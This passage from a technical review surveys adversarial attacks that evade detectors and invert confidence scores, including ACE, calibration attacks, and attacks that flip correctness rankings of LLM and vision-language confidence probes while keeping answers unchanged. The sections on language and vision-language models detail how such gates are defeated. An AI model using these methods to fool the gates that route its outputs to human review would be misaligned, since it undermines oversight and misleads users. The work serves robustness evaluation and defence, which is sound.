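If the midpoint is stable under noise but too many steps from the boundary, the search moves towards the original. If it is close to the boundary but fragile, the search moves back towards $x'$. If it fails both checks, the attack starts again from a new $x'$. (The paper's update rules for $\alpha$ go the other way, which contradicts its definition of $x_\alpha$, so anyone implementing the attack should check the direction.)

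On CIFAR-10, this cut the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and none of the attacks were detected. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 1%, also with no detections, within the budget Yu and colleagues had set. The trade-off they had measured came from their optimisation.

### A trade-off or a weak objective?

Kalita and Singh reported another apparent trade-off in 2026. They first attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with score-blind PGD and measured how well several scores ranked clean images above attacked ones. The table gives the AUROC at each budget.

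| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Stability of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score beat the MSP in all 42 runs at every budget. PGD made the model so confident on attacked images that a detector could catch them by flagging the most confident predictions. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so this detector would reach 0.895 at 4/255 and 0.977 at 8/255, well above the consistency score. It would be useless in a gate, which has to accept confident predictions, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping earlier. But its high AUROC shows that the results of a score-blind test depend heavily on the peculiarities of PGD.

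Excess confidence also explains why noise alone worked badly here, although it worked well for Roth and colleagues. In the earlier example, noise reduced the manipulated dog's lead from 20 to 12. With two classes, that large change in the logits lowers the MSP by only 0.000006. The consistency score uses labels and softmax probabilities, and faint noise hardly changes either when the prediction is very confident.

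For their adaptive attack, Kalita and Singh ran 20 steps of PGD on four of the networks. The attack maximises

$$\mathrm{CE}(x', y) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(T_k x', \hat{y}(x')\big) + \big|c(T_k x') - c(x')\big|\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(x, j)$ is the cross-entropy loss for class $j$, $T_k$ is one of the $K=6$ mild changes, $c$ is the MSP, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on stability. The first term rewards a wrong prediction, and the rest rewards predictions on the altered copies that match the current prediction.

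| Budget | $\lambda$ | Attacks that changed the prediction | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With $\lambda = 5$, the attacked images were more stable than clean ones, but few were misclassified. Kalita and Singh conclude that under this objective an attacker can fool the model or keep the image stable, but can rarely do both. They add that stronger attacks might achieve both, and they do not claim robustness.

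A defect in the objective could produce this pattern by itself. At the start of the attack, the current prediction $\hat{y}(x')$ is the correct label. The stability term therefore favors inputs whose altered copies are confidently classified as that label, which works against the first term. With $\lambda = 5$, the stability term outweighs the first term, so the attack begins by increasing confidence in the correct label.

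The table shows the effect in a two-class example where the altered copies have the same logits as the image, so the difference in MSP is zero. It gives the value of the objective as the image moves from the correct side of the boundary to the wrong side.

| Lead of the true class | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | -0.07 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.00 | -0.51 |
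| 0 | 0.69 | 0.00 | -2.77 |
| -2 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| -4 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.93 |

A stable error at the bottom of the table has the highest value in every column, so a perfect optimiser would find it, but PGD only moves uphill. With $\lambda = 0$, it can climb from a lead of 4 to a lead of -4. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective is flat where the image is classified correctly, and progress depends on small differences between the image and its copies. With $\lambda = 5$, the objective has a deep valley at the decision boundary, and PGD moves away from it. The respective success rates of 98%, 70% and 6% fit these three shapes.

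The detection figure of 0.09 is probably weak evidence of how stable attacks can make misclassified inputs look. The comparison appears, from its description, to cover all attacked images, most of which were still classified correctly. Among the attacked images, the consistency score ranked errors below correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.86, so the few successful attacks were generally less stable than the many failed ones.

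Two changes to the attack would remove the valley. The attacker could choose a wrong class at the start and raise its probability on the image and all six copies together, or cross the boundary with ordinary PGD and only then add the stability term. No one has tried either on this score, so how vulnerable it is remains unknown.

The attacks on the older detectors suggest that such a change would help a great deal. Roth and colleagues chose 8/255 because it was the smallest budget at which almost every plain attack succeeded. The logit-matching attacks met the extra condition at the same budget with no drop in success rate. The median filter and rounding that He and colleagues defeated also closely resemble the blur and JPEG compression in the consistency score.

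A stability check probably still forces an attacker to make larger changes. Feature squeezing nearly tripled the L2 change that an attacker needed. He et al. also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together, flagging an image if any one of them did, and the required change rose from 0.11 to 0.18. The increase was small partly because attacks transferred between detectors. Images built to fool either of two trained detectors also fooled the third, which measures how typical an image's features are, more than 90% of the time. Requiring a larger change matters if something else limits the attacker to changes near the minimum. No experiment has measured how much it matters for the consistency score at 4/255.

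### Adaptive tests of newer detectors

Later detectors still assume that attacked images respond abnormally to further changes, and their designers have tested some more thoroughly than others. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested their noise check for medical images only against attacks that did not take its score into account. The check relies on the same kind of change under noise as the log-odds test that logit matching defeated.

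*On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) describes a detector that uses a different trace. It attacks the input again in small steps and compares the network's gradients along the way. If PGD has already altered the image, the gradients point in more similar directions. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 80% of attacks at 16/255 but none at 2/255 or 4/255.

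Zhou and Patel discuss an adaptive attack but do not run one, because it would need second derivatives. The full matrix of second derivatives for an ImageNet image would take 84.4 GiB of memory. But, as with the credibility profile, an attacker needs only products of this matrix with vectors. Zhou and Patel also acknowledge that an attacker could evade the method more easily by using an attack that does not resemble PGD. They present the method as a way to study the traces of existing attacks and do not claim that it is a general defence.

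Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, did include an adaptive attack. USAD tests a batch of inputs against a reference set of clean images. One of its statistics compares how widely the network's internal features are spread in the two sets. With a similarity measure $k$ that equals 1 for identical features, the spread of a set is

$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[k(f(x), f(x'))\big]$$

where $f$ gives the features and $x$ and $x'$ are two images drawn from the set. The other statistic adds Gaussian noise to each image and compares how the features vary in response. To set the threshold, the method shuffles the two sets together many times and recomputes the combined statistic, which keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level.

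At 4/255, USAD detected nearly every batch of attacked images, even with ten images per batch. Zhou and colleagues report that it was also robust against their adaptive attack. This is better evidence than a test using attacks that ignore the score, but Roth and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also reported that their detectors withstood attacks they had designed themselves, and others later defeated those detectors. An independent test should include an attack that gives each altered image the features of a different clean image, with and without noise, since that would also reproduce the spread of a clean batch.

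USAD also tests a whole batch of images, rather than each image as a gate does. An alarm means that the batch differs from the reference set, which a harmless change such as a new scanner could also cause. It does not identify the altered image or show which predictions are wrong. A hospital could use USAD to decide when to send a whole batch to radiologists, but a single altered scan that an attacker slips into a large batch of clean ones would be hard to detect.

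## Attacks that change the score and leave the prediction alone

An attacker can defeat a gate without changing any predictions, by lowering the scores of correct predictions and raising those of wrong ones. A hospital's software would produce the same diagnoses as before, so staff who monitored only its overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

The example below has ten predictions, seven of them correct, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8.

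| Prediction | Score before | Accepted before | Score after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | Yes | 0.72 | No |
| Correct | 0.97 | Yes | 0.70 | No |
| Correct | 0.95 | Yes | 0.66 | No |
| Correct | 0.92 | Yes | 0.64 | No |
| Correct | 0.90 | Yes | 0.61 | No |
| Correct | 0.85 | Yes | 0.58 | No |
| Wrong | 0.75 | No | 0.96 | Yes |
| Correct | 0.70 | No | 0.52 | No |
| Wrong | 0.60 | No | 0.91 | Yes |
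| Wrong | 0.55 | No | 0.88 | Yes |

Accuracy over all ten predictions stays at 70%, but the AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0. Before the attack, the gate accepts six predictions, and all are right. Afterwards it accepts three, and all are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 makes it accept six again, but only three are right, so the user would do better with no gate.

### The ACE attack

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack that produces this inversion, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). It needs one gradient computation per image:

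1. Get the predicted label $\hat{y}$ and find the direction that raises the confidence score $\kappa$ for that label, $\eta = \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \kappa(x, \hat{y})$.
2. If the label is correct, move to $x - \epsilon\eta$, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move to $x + \epsilon\eta$, which raises it.
3. Run the model on the altered image. If the label is still $\hat{y}$, stop.
4. Otherwise halve $\epsilon$ and return to step 2. After 15 failed attempts, leave the image as it was.

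The white-box version takes the gradient from the target model. The black-box version takes it from a group of substitute networks and queries the target only for its labels, so hiding the scores does not prevent the attack.

ACE needs smaller changes than an ordinary attack because it does not have to push the image across the decision boundary. It also does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction scores higher in confidence than a correct one. Its main weakness is that the attacker must know the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply them, or that some attackers would not care which predictions are correct. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every loan approval and lower that of every refusal.

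### Damage to softmax, ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

The table gives the error rate among accepted predictions on ImageNet, averaged over all levels of coverage. With an uninformative score, this average would equal the network's overall error rate. The budgets are L-infinity limits on the perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Score and network | Overall error rate | No attack | Black-box, 0.005 | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 |
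|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| MSP, EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| MSP, MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 34.3% | 62.3% |

After ACE attacked EfficientNet-B0 with white-box access and a budget of 0.005, almost all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. If a network's error rate is $e$, a perfectly inverted ranking gives an average error rate of $e + e\ln(1/e)$, which is 55.8% for this network. ACE reached 55.3%, so a stronger attack could have made the ranking only slightly worse without changing the predicted labels.

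A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase it, along with some of the changes that ACE halved from 0.005. The results for the smallest budget therefore apply only to an attacker who can pass unrounded values to the network.

In the black-box tests, ResNet50 was affected most because the substitutes were ten other ResNet50s. The ensemble results in the table also used substitutes of the ensemble's own type. With substitutes of other types, the ensemble's average error rate was 18.2% instead of 27.9%.

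SelectiveNet is a network that learns its own rejection rule during training. Galil and El-Yaniv used ACE to attack two versions trained on CIFAR-10, with white-box access and a budget of 0.005. At unchanged coverage, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.12% to 8.0% for a ResNet18 and from 0.67% to 8.3% for a VGG16. ACE moved practically all the errors into the accepted group, and the rates stayed below 10% only because the networks make few errors. The ResNet18 misclassifies 5.2% of all images and accepts 65%, so its error rate among accepted predictions would be 8.0% if it accepted every error. The same calculation gives 8.3% for the VGG16.

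Those attacks followed the gradient of the softmax probability, although SelectiveNet uses a separate output to decide what to reject. Attacking that output directly did slightly less damage. Softmax was usually the better target for dropout too, but not always, so an evaluator should try attacking both softmax and the score itself. For a VGG16 with ten dropout runs, Galil and El-Yaniv measured an average error rate of 40.8% when they attacked softmax and 52.1% when they attacked the dropout score.

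### Calibration attacks

A gate with a fixed threshold can also fail if an attacker shifts all the scores in the same direction. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested four ways of changing a model's confidence without changing its predicted label. It measured the damage by the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The table shows black-box results for a ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy on CIFAR-100, at an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

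| Attack | Effect on confidence | Average confidence | ECE | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91.6% | 0.05 | None |
| Underconfidence | Lowers it for all predictions | 46.5% | 0.54 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | Raises it for all predictions | 99.6% | 0.12 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it for correct predictions, raises it for wrong ones | 50.2% | 0.61 | 73 |
| Random confidence | Moves it towards a random target | 51.4% | 0.56 | 69 |

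The attacks apply random square-shaped changes and keep those that improve the objective without changing the label. They need the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

ECE is a poor measure of how much an attack harms a gate. The overconfidence attack has the lowest ECE of the four attacks, but its average confidence is 99.6%. A gate that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.9 could therefore reject at most about 4% of them, although 12% are wrong. The underconfidence attack would send most of the images to reviewers.

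In theory, maximum miscalibration could raise the ECE to 0.99 here. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the lower measured value to the limited number of attack steps. The attack's objective is probably another cause. To lower confidence, the attack shrinks the gap between the two most likely classes and stops when they are nearly tied. If no other class is likely, both end up at about 50%, far above 1%, the lowest confidence possible with 100 classes.

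Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images with confidence near 90%, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it to about 99%. The softmax function explains part of the difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% changes the logit margin by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4. An attacker may therefore need fewer queries to flood reviewers with correct predictions than to get errors accepted.

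The white-box version of maximum miscalibration, with ten steps of PGD, reached an ECE of only 0.19 on the same network, which suggests the attack was weak. Obadinma and colleagues had randomly discarded up to 95% of each update to avoid changing labels.

Detectors of adversarial images were also less accurate on these attacks. SpectralDefense, which looks for unusual frequencies in a network's internal features, separated ordinary square-based attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC was 0.71 for the underconfidence attack and 0.52, close to chance, for the overconfidence attack.

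### Lowering uncertainty without knowing the true label

An attacker who only wants every prediction to look certain does not need the true labels. The most effective attack that Ledda and colleagues tried on dropout raises the average probability of the class the model already predicts. This reduced the variance between dropout runs more than minimising the variance directly did, and accuracy did not fall. They tested only attacks that lower uncertainty, with L-infinity budgets up to 8/255.

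Ledda and colleagues found deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more robust than single networks. The two studies measured different things. Ledda and colleagues ran 150 steps of PGD and mainly measured how far the variance fell. It fell to about $10^{-6}$ for ensembles and $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv took one step and measured the ranking, which is what matters for a gate. A low variance does not harm the ranking if it is equally low for every image.

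Unfamiliar images are an obvious target because a network cannot classify them correctly. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The gate accepted only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, and the attack used ten steps of PGD to raise the network's confidence in the class it already predicted.

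SNGP estimates uncertainty by applying a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is less certain far from its training data, to the network's features. At a budget of 0.016, or about 4/255, its rejection rate fell from 90% to 2%. DUQ, which measures the distance to the centre of each class, went from rejecting every image to rejecting 72% at the same budget and 4% at about 16/255. DUE, another method based on a Gaussian process, still rejected about 80% at every budget, but this robustness did not carry over to another pair of datasets. When Zeng and colleagues trained DUE on handwritten digits and attacked images of letters with a budget of 0.1, its rejection rate fell from 69% to 1%.

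### Attacks on Bayesian uncertainty

A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters and averages its predictions over that distribution. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed an attack that moves such an average $\mu(x')$ towards a chosen target $G^*$ by minimising

$$J(x') = \|\mu(x') - G^*\|_2^2$$

The gradient is $2(\mu(x') - G^*)^\top \nabla\mu(x')$. The attacker can estimate each factor by drawing random parameters and predictions. Using separate draws for the two factors makes the estimate of their product correct on average. To raise uncertainty, the attacker chooses a target that gives every class the same probability.

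Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on handwritten digits and measured the entropy of its predictions on digits and on letters. Entropy was higher for letters without an attack. Raising the entropy of the digits with an L2 budget of 0.5 made entropy nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but at the same budget it almost removed the difference. The attack does not hold the label fixed, so some digits may have changed class. Adding ACE's label check would prevent this.

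In simple models, the training data limit how much uncertainty an attacker can add. For Bayesian linear regression with known noise, the variance of a prediction is $x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x + \sigma^2$. An attacker who changes $x$ affects only the first term, which shrinks as the training set grows. Even with ten training examples, Arce and colleagues could not quadruple the variance by moving a point near the training data a distance of 1.

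### Recalibration and adversarial training

Obadinma and colleagues ran maximum miscalibration against several defences. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training with calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
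| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant chosen on clean data, so it cannot correct calibration errors that appear only under attack. Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling to correct these errors. It moves low confidences into a narrow range of high ones, which lowers the ECE because most predictions are correct. But it keeps the confidences in the same order, so at a given coverage a gate would accept the same predictions, including the same wrong ones.

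Adversarial Attack on Attackers slightly alters the model's outputs to send query-based attacks in the wrong direction. Black-box ACE gets its direction from substitute networks, so the altered outputs would not mislead it. The comparison used the same attack on every defence. A stricter test would redesign the attack for each defence.

Attacks that follow a defended network's own gradients are a more adaptive test. Galil and El-Yaniv applied white-box ACE to an EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on adversarial examples. At a perturbation size of 0.0005, the network's average error rate was 14.5%, about half the ordinary version's 29.2%. At 0.005 it was 57.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 55.3%. Zeng and colleagues' most robust ensemble, also trained on adversarial examples, still rejected 90% of attacked house numbers at 0.016 and 70% at 0.063. Both tests used a single gradient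 step, so a multi-step attack might do more damage.

Standard adversarial training prepares a network for attacks that cause errors, but ACE and the calibration attacks leave the predicted label unchanged. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, proposed training on a distribution of possible attacks instead of a single worst case. A defender could include attacks that preserve the label in that distribution.

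### What follows for scores that perturb the input

None of the scores targeted in these attacks is computed by perturbing the input. Ensembles and dropout vary the model, while softmax, SelectiveNet, DUQ, DUE and SNGP need only the original image. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about perturbation-based scores.

A label with a small logit margin takes less perturbation to flip. ACE shrinks the margins of correct predictions and widens those of wrong ones, so it should lower label stability for correct predictions and raise it for wrong ones. The effect is less certain for scores that also measure how fast the margin changes, such as the credibility profile, because an attack may alter that rate as well.

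Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack on their consistency score provides some direct evidence that an attacker can raise this score while most labels stay the same, since the attack produced few errors when it put the largest weight on stability. Raising the score of an existing error should be easier than creating a new, stable error, because both parts of the objective favour the same label when it is already wrong.

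Obadinma and colleagues also tested a classifier that averages its output over Gaussian noise added to the image. They used 100 CIFAR-100 images and attacks built on the ordinary network. The attacks made little clear difference to a proven lower bound on the average confidence, although the error bars were wide. However, the underconfidence attack reduced the averaged classifier's accuracy from 74% to 59%, even though it had left the ordinary network's labels unchanged. An attack can therefore preserve the original prediction but change the prediction on noisy copies, which would lower a credibility score based on stability. These attacks were not designed to account for the averaging, so one aimed at the averaged confidence could do more harm.

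Averaging the score over altered copies of the input, as in test-time augmentation, makes an attack harder because a change that moves the score on one copy may do little on another. The gradient of the average is the average of the copies' gradients. Suppose each copy's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 2, all at right angles to each other. For a small L2 change, the largest possible effect is proportional to the length of the gradient, which is $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.2$ for one copy and $\sqrt{1+4/16} \approx 1.1$ for the average of 16. The attacker therefore needs a change about twice as large for the same effect, but adding more copies does not remove the shared part. If the copies use random noise, one can prove a limit on how fast the average changes with the input, but not that it stays constant.

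Ensembles, which average over models instead of altered copies, show the same pattern. Against white-box ACE at 0.0005, Galil and El-Yaniv measured an average error rate of 13.4% for ten ResNet50s and 26.9% for one. At 0.005, the rates were 51.1% and 55.5%. Averaging over altered copies of an image may protect less than averaging over models, because the copies all pass through the same network and their gradients probably have more in common than those of separately trained networks.

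An evaluator can test such a score directly by using the averaged score as $\kappa$ in ACE, averaging the gradient over the copies, and taking several small steps instead of one. The label check should use whichever prediction the system reports, because the original image and the average can give different labels.

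## Scores for language and vision-language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Text has no counterpart to changing each pixel of an image by up to 8/255. Inserting "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning of a question, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A small change to a text therefore usually means one that preserves its meaning. *SECA* (2025) requires an altered prompt to mean the same as the original and to read coherently, which rules out the strings of nonsense that earlier attacks inserted. A program usually has to check whether two texts mean the same, so this perturbation budget is only as reliable as that check.

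Answers are also hard to compare, because two correct answers can share hardly any words. A stability score for text needs a way to vary the question and a way to compare the answers.

### Agreement across paraphrases

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, vary the prompt in three ways: they paraphrase it, add meaningless characters such as extra question marks, or change the system message, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question. They can also change the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If $y_0$ is the answer to the original prompt $x_0$ and $y_i$ the answer to variant $x_i$, the score is

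$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two texts are. The weight $w_i = s(x_0, x_i)$ gives less influence to variants less similar to the original prompt.

In one SPUQ example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered "no", with a probability of 92%. It then answered four paraphrases of the question with "yes", "no", "yes" and "no", with probabilities of 83%, 97%, 94% and 95%. Two of the four answers match the original, so with equal weights the score is 0.50, and a gate with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the answer. SPUQ also has a version that averages the model's confidence in the individual answers. That average is 0.92 here, because GPT-3 gave every answer a high probability, including the two that contradicted its original answer.

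SPUQ's calibration error was about half that of the alternatives across five models and four question-answering datasets. Rewording and raising the temperature both contributed to the gain. Newer systems have since overtaken all the models tested, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Agreement in meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, leave the question alone and ask it ten times with different random seeds. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then compute the entropy over the groups:

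$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

The entropy is 0.80 if the ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning and each answer counts equally, and zero if all ten mean the same. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer.

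Semantic entropy is closely related to perturbation-based scores but is not strictly one of them, because the input stays the same. It detects answers that vary arbitrarily, but Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. GPT-3, for example, would mostly have repeated its "no" if asked the Jay-Z question repeatedly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

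For models that accept images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a score computed by making small changes to the image while keeping the question fixed. Correct answers may also score badly. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash frequently failed when an image was shifted by a few pixels or a question was harmlessly reworded.

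### Stability of internal states

Asking a model many times is expensive. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, developed CCPS, which generates the answer once and perturbs the model's internal state instead of its input. For each token of the answer, CCPS takes the hidden state $H_0$, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. It moves this state in the direction $d$ that most quickly makes the chosen token less likely:

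$$H_s = H_0 + \epsilon_s d, \qquad d = \frac{\nabla_{H_0} L}{\|\nabla_{H_0} L\|_2}, \qquad L = -\log P(t \mid H_0)$$

The method moves the state in five steps, up to a length of 20, and records how the probabilities change, including how far the state has to move before another token becomes the most probable. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked correct or incorrect, turns these measurements into a score.

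On four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, CCPS raised the AUROC by an average of 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier method, though the comparison did not include SPUQ or semantic entropy. Every measurement CCPS takes is a function of the original hidden state and the model's fixed output layer. The perturbation therefore adds no information that the hidden state lacks, and the gain must come from making better use of that state. Rewording a question or altering an image, by contrast, sends new input through the whole model.

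### An attack that leaves every character of the answer unchanged

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), several of whom had helped develop CCPS, attacked it and six other scores in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They tested models that answer questions about images. As in ACE, the attacker tries to lower confidence in correct answers and raise it in wrong ones without changing any answer. The attacker has white-box access and can change only the image, by at most 8/255 per pixel value.

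The attack ran 15 steps of PGD on the image, once to push the score down and once to push it up. It kept only images for which every token of the original answer still ranked ahead of the next-best token by a margin. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then saved each image as an 8-bit file, generated the answer again and required it to match the original byte for byte. Of 12,000 items, 11,959 passed. If no acceptable change moved the score in the harmful direction, the item kept its original score.

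The seven scores were:

- the probability of the answer's tokens;
- two probes, P(IK) and SAPLMA, which are small classifiers that predict correctness from hidden states;
- CCPS and a differentiable version of it;
- a combination of the individual scores;
- a probe tied to the directions in the hidden state that determine the answer.

Each row of the table gives median AUROCs for 1,000 questions, half of them answered correctly. GQA and VQAv2 contain varied questions about photographs, while POPE's answers are all "yes" or "no". Only two scores had the separate calibration data needed for a fair test without labels, so the last column is the median of those two.

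| Model | Benchmark | No attack | Attacker knows which answers are correct | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | GQA | 0.797 | 0.016 | 0.291 |
| | VQAv2 | 0.724 | 0.015 | 0.391 |
| | POPE | 0.779 | 0.000 | 0.308 |
| Molmo2-4B | GQA | 0.780 | 0.009 | 0.353 |
| | VQAv2 | 0.787 | 0.039 | 0.367 |
| | POPE | 0.795 | 0.000 | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | GQA | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.327 |
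| | VQAv2 | 0.758 | 0.020 | 0.354 |
| | POPE | 0.745 | 0.000 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-3-12B | GQA | 0.745 | 0.060 | 0.432 |
| | VQAv2 | 0.774 | 0.086 | 0.435 |
| | POPE | 0.733 | 0.008 | 0.362 |

With labels, the attack pushed 83 of the 84 combinations of score, model and benchmark below chance. CCPS never kept an AUROC above 0.067.

The near-zero AUROCs mainly show how far the scores can move. The attacker uses the labels to lower the score of every correct answer and raise that of every wrong one, so even an uninformative score would end up with an AUROC near zero if it moved far enough. The attack without labels is closer to what a real attacker could do. It treats a high original score as a sign that the answer is correct, then pushes high scores down and low scores up to reverse the ranking. This attack reduced the AUROCs of the two scores to between 0.26 and 0.46. Exactly reversing a ranking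 with an AUROC of 0.78 would give 0.22.

Keeping the answer fixed only requires the same token to remain the most probable at each position, so the other probabilities can still change. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues also limited the change in the whole distribution to a KL divergence of 0.2 nats, 62% of the inversion of SAPLMA remained. At 0.05 nats, 36% remained, and three of the four models returned towards chance. Limiting changes in the probabilities therefore weakens the attack, but a gate cannot impose that limit on an attacker.

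The attacker needs control of the image and access to the model's gradients, which is possible when the model's parameters are public. Each image needs its own perturbation, and the perturbations do not transfer to other models. Recompressing the image as a JPEG at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attack could move the scores by between a quarter and two thirds. Some of the perturbations were visible on close inspection.

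### Pairs with the same answer and pairs with different answers

To explain the collapse, Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the pairs of correct and wrong answers behind the AUROC into two kinds. In some pairs, the two answers are the same text, such as "yes" given correctly for one image and wrongly for another. In the rest, the texts differ. If a share $w$ of the pairs has the same text, then

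$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{cross}}$ are the AUROCs within the same-answer and different-answer pairs. This holds exactly for any scores, because it only regroups the terms of an average.

In a same-answer pair, the text doesn't indicate which answer is correct, so all information about correctness has to come from the score. The attack can remove that information if the ranges over which it can move the two scores overlap. In a different-answer pair, the text may also help, because some answers are correct more often than others, and the attack has to overcome that advantage too. The table shows the results for the probe tied to the answer, including the only one of the 84 combinations that stayed above 0.5.

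| Model and benchmark | $w$ | Same-answer pairs with overlapping ranges | $A_{\text{same}}$ | $A_{\text{cross}}$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, POPE | 0.498 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Molmo, POPE | 0.525 | 35.9% | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.520 |
| Molmo, GQA | 0.066 | 44.1% | 0.450 | 0.279 | 0.291 |
| Molmo, VQAv2 | 0.051 | 38.4% | 0.514 | 0.236 | 0.250 |

On POPE, about half the pairs share an answer for each model. The attack could merge almost all of InternVL's ranges but only about a third of Molmo's. Molmo's ranges were also hard to merge on the other benchmarks, but this made little difference because so few pairs shared an answer there. Molmo's value of 0.520 on POPE has a confidence interval that includes 0.5, so the attack did not invert the score but did make it useless to a gate.

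Long answers are almost never identical, so only pairs with different answers remain. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a reasoning prompt to get answers with median lengths of 77 to 97 tokens from three models. Molmo's median was about 25 tokens without the prompt. Only about 3% of attack steps preserved the longer answers. P(IK) still fell from 0.67 to 0.38 on Gemma and from 0.68 to 0.43 on Molmo, while both probes stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. Token probability collapsed on all four models. Neither model size nor answer length explained why the probes were more robust on InternVL and LLaVA.

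### What happens to a gate

To measure the practical harm, Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a gate that accepts or rejects answers based on the combined score. They set its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images, so it rejected about 450 of the 500 wrong answers in each pool. They then tested the gate on images from the attack on token probability, which did not target the gate. In the worst case, the gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected, or about 380.

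For InternVL on POPE, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, in a pool where half of all answers were correct. In real use, the models are right more than half the time. After adjusting for each model's normal error rate, accepted answers were still less accurate than all answers together in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. When the attack aimed directly at the gate, they were less accurate in all 12.

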